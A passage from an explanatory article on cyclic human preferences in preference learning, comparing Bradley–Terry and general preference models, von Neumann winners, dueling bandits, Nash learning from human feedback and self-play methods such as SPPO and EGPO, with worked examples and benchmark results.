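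Suppose there are n options, the true table satisfies a cap of C·n, and people compare each pair with a probability of about p. The average squared error of the estimated probabilities is then at most of order C/√(pn), and Lee and Chen prove that no method has a better rate in the worst case. Under Bradley–Terry, if people compare every pair once, the error shrinks like 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many options. Allowing for cycles makes learning slower, because halving the error then takes four times as many.

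Whether this is worthwhile depends on the data. Lee and Chen compared the two models on professional matches in the video game StarCraft II and in men's tennis:

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Test accuracy, pairwise scores | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Test accuracy, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

StarCraft players choose among units that counter one another, so cycles are plausible. The more flexible model predicted StarCraft results clearly better but did slightly worse on tennis, which suggests that a single ranking describes tennis players well.

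In the fitted StarCraft model, 70% of triples violate strong transitivity, but that doesn't mean 70% are cycles. The three emails to the professor would also violate this condition. Even if every pair's probability were an independent random number between 0 and 1, only 75% of triples would violate it and only 25% would be cycles. The difference in accuracy is better evidence, though it may not come entirely from game strategy. The matches span 2010 to 2016, and neither model uses dates. If two players met only while one of them was in top form, pooling the years could make their results look intransitive even if there was a clear ranking at every moment.

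### Preference models for chatbots

A chatbot can give too many answers to list in a table, so a neural network has to compute the scores. One kind of network takes two answers together and predicts the winner. It can represent any cycle, but it has to run once per pair, or 4,950 times to compare 100 answers. Zhang and co-authors' general preference model runs only once per answer. It turns each answer into a list of 2d numbers and combines two lists with a skew-symmetric formula like the one above.

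Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of this model. With two numbers per answer, it can't represent three poor answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. An arrow beats only the arrows less than 180° ahead of it, and arrows within such a half-circle have a definite order, so they can't form a cycle. Longer lists of numbers can represent this example, but for any fixed length there is some larger cycle for which the model can't represent an answer that beats every member.

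Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the score:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + (cyclic part).

The cyclic part is bounded, so an answer with a high enough reward can beat everything else. In a test on artificial data with one dominant answer and a cycle among the other three, accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant answer, which appears in half of the six pairs. It then rose towards 100% for the models that learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers per answer. A general preference model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle.

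On real data the differences are small. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several answers. With the smaller base model, the best hybrid scored 57.6%, the best general preference model 56.4% and Bradley–Terry 55.9%. With the larger one, the hybrid scored 71.0% and the other two 70.1% each. A variant that let the arrows in the cyclic part differ in length scored 71.3%. Removing one such design detail from the larger model changed the score by up to one point, about the size of the hybrid's lead over Bradley–Terry. They also emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, which with the larger base model was 0.98 percentage points, or one question out of 102.

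The split into a reward and a cyclic part isn't exact either, because it requires the answers' lists to average zero, and in one trained model the averages were about 0.13 and −0.51. The "cyclic" part may therefore contain some of the ranking, so its size isn't a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Three kinds of winner

A model of the pairwise probabilities doesn't determine which option to choose. The three emails to the professor show how the possible targets differ. In the original example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If A instead beats C only 40% of the time, the preferences form a cycle.

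| | A beats C 60% | A beats C 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | A | None |
| Borda winner | B | B |
| Von Neumann winner | A | A 75%, B 17%, C 8% |

A Condorcet winner is always the only von Neumann winner, because any lottery that sometimes picks another option would lose to it. In a three-option cycle, the von Neumann winner picks each option with probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A gets the highest probability because B beats C by a wide margin. A loses only to C, and a rival who picks C risks losing heavily to B.

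The lottery ties exactly with each of the three emails. Against A, for example, it wins 0.75 × 50% + 0.17 × 45% + 0.08 × 60% of the time, which is exactly 50% when the weights aren't rounded.

Wang and colleagues note that economists have studied such lotteries since the 1960s under the name "maximal lotteries". They cite a 2016 proof that no other rule satisfies two consistency conditions. The first is that a lottery that wins in each of two separate groups of people must also win when the groups merge. The second is that adding near-duplicates of one option must not change the probabilities of the others. Near-duplicates can, however, change which option has the highest Bradley–Terry reward. In a symmetric cycle of three options, the lottery gives each a probability of one third. If two identical versions replace B, they share B's third and the other two options keep theirs.

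### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

Treat the choice as a game in which two players each pick a lottery. If the first player picks p and the second picks r, the first player's payoff is the winning margin

m(p, r) = Σ p_i · r_j · [q(i, j) − ½],

where the sum runs over all pairs of options.

1. Swapping the players flips the sign, so m(p, r) = −m(r, p).
2. Let v be the largest margin that the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. In symbols, v = max_p min_r m(p, r).
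3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the order of the maximum and minimum makes no difference, so v = min_r max_p m(p, r).
4. By step 1, this equals min_r max_p [−m(r, p)], which is −max_r min_p m(r, p). That is −v, because the players' names don't matter.
5. So v = −v, and v must be zero. Some lottery therefore guarantees a margin of at least zero against every rival.

The proof assumes only that q(i, j) + q(j, i) = 1. It does not require utilities, a link function or transitivity. When both players use such a lottery, neither can gain by switching, so the pair of lotteries is a Nash equilibrium.

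### Two learners in one duel

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can find this equilibrium by playing against itself. Sparring, a method from Ailon and colleagues, does this with two competing bandit algorithms, one choosing the left option and the other the right. Saha and Gaillard (2022) show in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* that this method works without utilities.

Suppose the two algorithms pick i and j in some round, and compare their results with always choosing a fixed option k. The left algorithm would have won with probability q(k, j) and the right one with probability q(k, i). Their actual chances of winning add up to 1. The sum of their two regrets for the round is therefore

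q(k, j) + q(k, i) − 1,

which is exactly twice the usual dueling-bandit regret against k. The expected dueling regret is thus the average of the two algorithms' regrets, whatever the preferences look like.

The difficulty is that each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing, so guarantees for ordinary bandits with fixed reward distributions don't apply. Saha and Gaillard use a bandit algorithm that works in both changing and stable environments. If there is a Condorcet winner, their regret is of order

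log T · Σ 1/Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the margin by which the Condorcet winner beats option i. This matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor. With 50 options, each of which loses to the winner by five percentage points, the sum is 980. Interleaved Filter's second version has a similar bound but needs strong transitivity, whereas here the losing options can form any number of cycles among themselves.

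If the preferences change arbitrarily from round to round, the regret against the best fixed option over T rounds is still at most of order √(KT) for K options. This bound is also useful when the preferences are stable but have no Condorcet winner. It implies that no fixed option can beat a lottery that draws at random from all the options the two algorithms have picked so far by more than about √(K/T) on average. The lottery therefore approaches a von Neumann winner as T grows.

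### Situations and longer tasks

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) applies the von Neumann winner to learners that see features of each situation before choosing. The learner has a set of rules that map situations to options, and it looks for a lottery over those rules. It may need a lottery even if every answer has a utility. Suppose a chatbot receives three prompts equally often and has three rules. From best to worst, the rules rank 1-2-3 on the first prompt, 2-3-1 on the second and 3-1-2 on the third. Counting wins across the prompts then produces a cycle, as it did for the three annotators who ranked the emails. The chatbot wouldn't need a lottery if it could use the best rule for each prompt.

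One of their algorithms has low regret even if an adversary chooses the data, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. Two others need far less time and memory if the learner has a subroutine that solves classification problems over the set of rules.

Wang and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Each player controls one of two copies of the task and sees only that copy, because the finished policy will have to work alone. At the end, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player with the preferred one wins. Any equilibrium of this game gives a von Neumann winner for the original task.

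If the comparison depends only on how each attempt ends, both players can run existing reinforcement learning algorithms designed for rewards that change unpredictably. If such an algorithm's regret over K attempts is at most β√K, then 16β²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the equilibrium. Halving ε quadruples this number. If people judge the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use a different algorithm that keeps every model of the task that is consistent with the data. The number of attempts it needs is provably bounded, but the computation may be impractical.

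### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues apply the same target to chatbots. They first train a preference model that takes two answers together as input. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears in the training data, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards do when the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

The chatbot is then trained toward an equilibrium of a slightly modified game. Each player's payoff is its win rate minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for moving away from the initial chatbot. The penalty keeps the answers close to those the preference model was trained on and guarantees that the game has only one equilibrium.

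Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. It forms an opponent by blending the current policy π with the initial policy μ. The probability of each answer is proportional to π^(1−ητ) · μ^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. It computes each answer's win rate against this opponent.
3. It multiplies the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(η × win rate) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the new policy.

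If the initial chatbot in the cyclic version of the example writes each of the three emails a third of the time, A wins 48% of the time against it, B 63% and C 38%. After one step with η = 1, the new probabilities are about 33%, 38% and 30%. The first step therefore shifts probability towards B, the Borda winner. But as B becomes more common, A's win rate rises because A beats B, and later steps shift probability towards A.

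Munos and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The bound applies to the last policy, so the learner doesn't need to store earlier ones. But it is loose when the penalty weight τ is small. With the values from their experiment, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 12.5, which allows a policy very far from equilibrium.

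The theorem also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't possible in a language model. The practical version instead samples one answer from the current policy and one from the blended policy, compares them with the preference model, and adjusts the network slightly. It blends the policies one token at a time, which isn't quite the same as blending the probabilities of whole answers.

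### Does the equilibrium represent everyone?

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward does. In their example with three types of people who each care about only one pair of options, the first type always prefers option 2 to option 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the others 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium is

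| Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 + ε/2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 1/3 − ε |

These shares change smoothly with the population, unlike the choice of a chatbot that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward.

But the shares don't follow each option's support. Suppose the first type grows from 32% to 35% of the population and the other two shrink equally. People of the first type prefer option 2 to option 1 and have no preference about option 3. Yet option 2's share falls from 34% to 32.5%, while option 3's rises. This happens because the equilibrium shares must leave no rival with an advantage, which can move an option's share in the opposite direction to its support.

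### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size. The preference model agreed with people on at most about 78% of test pairs, and the reward model on at most about 76%. They then trained several summarisers for 10,000 steps each, starting from the same initial model. To compare two summarisers, a larger language model, PaLM 2, judged 2,000 pairs of their summaries, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

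| Opponent during training | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% initial policy | 59.8% |
| Blend, 25% initial policy | 51.9% |
| Blend, 37.5% initial policy | 56.1% |
| Blend, 50% initial policy | 50.1% |
| Blend, 75% initial policy | 28.4% |
| Initial policy only | 14.8% |

The best blend clearly beat RLHF, while self-play roughly tied with it. But the win rate fell by eight points between the first two blends and then rose by four, which suggests that chance variation in training matters. Picking the best of several blends also makes the method look better than it is. Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that one method is better than another, since RLHF and Nash learning relied on different models of the preferences.

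The researchers compared 14 summarisers with one another, and the best blend beat the other 13. The only cycles were among four models of nearly equal strength, with margins of 1.2 percentage points or less, well within the margin of error. A single ranking would therefore describe the 14 summarisers almost perfectly. The preference model may still have contained cycles between individual summaries, but the experiment doesn't show that handling them produced the improvement.

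### Self-play and its convergence

Self-play methods such as SPPO use the current policy as the opponent. In each round, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training then adds η × (win rate − ½) to the logarithm of each answer's probability. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of the time becomes about 22% more likely.

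The average of the policies from all rounds approaches a von Neumann winner. Each policy has a win rate of ½ against itself. By a standard result for this type of update, with a suitable step size, none of the n fixed options would have had an average win rate against these policies more than √(ln n / (2T)) above ½ over T rounds. So no option's win rate against the average policy exceeds ½ by more than that margin, which is 0.7 percentage points for three options and 10,000 rounds. Letting T grow gives a second proof that a von Neumann winner exists.

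For a chatbot, n is the number of possible answers. With 500-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln n is about 5,400. Guaranteeing a margin of five percentage points would then take about a million rounds. Developers run only a few rounds, so the guarantee does little to explain their results.

The current policy may also keep circling the equilibrium while the average approaches it. Using the average would mean storing every past version of the chatbot and picking one at random for each answer. Recent work therefore tries to make the last policy converge. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compare the known guarantees, some of which are summarised here without logarithmic factors:

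| Method | What converges | Error in the game with a penalty, after T rounds | Rounds to get within ε in the game without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average policy | No result given | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | 1/T | No result given |
| ONPO | Average policy | No result given | 1/ε |
| EGPO | Last policy | (1 − ητ)^T | 1/ε |

EGPO looks one step ahead. It first computes how the policy would change in response to its current self, then returns to the starting point and updates the policy using win rates against the predicted version. In a cycle, a learner that responds only to the current policy keeps responding to a policy that has already changed, and looking ahead counteracts this. Each round requires two sets of win rates instead of one. If the win rates are noisy, the policy still converges at the same rate, but only to within a distance that depends on the noise.

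Many earlier methods define each new policy as the solution to a separate training problem. Developers can solve these problems only approximately, so errors build up. Zhou and colleagues derive an equivalent form of EGPO that needs only ordinary gradient steps. In their language-model tests, EGPO had higher win rates than the baselines after the same number of passes through the data.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapt self-play to image generators. The exact update requires each image's win rate against the previous policy. Because estimating these win rates is resource-intensive, they train on single choices between pairs of images, using the kind of logistic loss that fits a Bradley–Terry reward. They report better results than existing preference-based methods for image generators.

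A method can train with a Bradley–Terry loss without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When a single policy writes both answers in each pair, the balance equations that Munos and colleagues derive imply that the fitted reward ranks those answers by their win rates against that policy. RLHF that collects new comparisons after every small update is therefore already close to self-play. Large updates are riskier because the chatbot can jump from one option in a cycle to the next.

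### Is a lottery worth having?

A von Neumann winner protects against a rival that knows the learner's lottery and picks the best reply. Most chatbot users see a single answer with no rival, so this protection may matter little to them. In the cyclic version of the emails, a learner that always writes B would lose 55% of the time to a rival that always writes A. The lottery removes that risk, but it sometimes gives the student C, which loses to B 95% of the time. Against a rival that picks among the three emails at random, B wins 63% of the time and the lottery only 50%.

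A developer who knows which rivals matter could maximise the win rate against them instead. The von Neumann winner makes more sense when the rival is unknown, or when the developer wants a result that doesn't depend on the list of alternatives. Chatbots already randomise their answers to some extent, so a lottery is technically feasible. A lottery is harder to justify for a medical question, where two patients with the same symptoms might expect the same advice.

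The game also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Munos and colleagues show that this can matter even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose three answers have utilities of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the chatbot can only give the second answer if it gives the first twice as often. Mixing the first two in this ratio gives an average utility of 0.73, higher than the third answer's 0.69. But the third answer beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, so a learner that maximises its win rate picks the third.

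Rewards fitted to comparisons don't necessarily do better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study people who disagree but each follow a Bradley–Terry model. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers i to j with probability F(β(u_i − u_j)), where a larger β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility across people to the average the method achieves. For Nash learning, distortion is about β/2 when β is large, and no method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a lower one.

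A short calculation gives the upper limit. Let x be one person's utility for an option drawn from the von Neumann winner, and y the same person's utility for the option with the highest average utility. For any x and y between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve implies that

F(β(x − y)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·x − c·y, where c = F(β) − ½.

We now average both sides over all the people and over the lottery. The left side's average can't be negative, because the von Neumann winner doesn't lose to any option. So the average of y is at most β/(4c) times the average of x. When β is large, c is close to ½ and this factor is about β/2.

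The ratio can be this bad. Suppose β is 10, and 9% of people give email A a utility of 1 and email B a utility of 0. The other 91% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.02. B wins just over half the comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner, but A's average utility is 0.09, about five times B's 0.018.

Standard RLHF and DPO have a worst-case ratio of at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. With a penalty for moving away from the initial chatbot, their ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in these cases. This guarantee may be a better reason to use Nash learning than cycles are, since people certainly disagree, but nobody knows how often annotators' majority preferences form cycles. However, the guarantee concerns the worst case, and it gets weaker as people become more consistent, because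 their choices then contain less information about how much they care.

### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

Huang and colleagues also used their hybrid model to train chatbots. In one test, the starting model was Gemma-2-9B, and the measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a chatbot's answers with a fixed set of reference answers and corrects for length:

| Training | Win rate |
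|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 38.4% |
| Self-play with a Bradley–Terry preference model | 48.8% |
| Modified self-play with the hybrid model | 52.2% |

Self-play with Bradley–Terry, which can't represent cycles, accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The remaining 3.4 points come from changing both the preference model and the training schedule, so they don't measure the effect of cycles alone.

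In round t, the schedule multiplies the ranking part of the score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has a weight of zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. When the researchers used the same preference model to train a smaller chatbot, the chatbot scored 44.75% on the same benchmark with this schedule, 1.75 points more than with self-play that used the cyclic part at full strength from the start. The improvement may come from learning the ranking first, as Huang and colleagues intended, or from giving the cyclic part less influence.

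A more direct test would be to find prompts on which people's majority preferences form a cycle, collect repeated comparisons to rule out noise, and check whether the methods differ more on those prompts than on others. Neither the summarisation experiment nor these chatbot benchmarks separate out such prompts.
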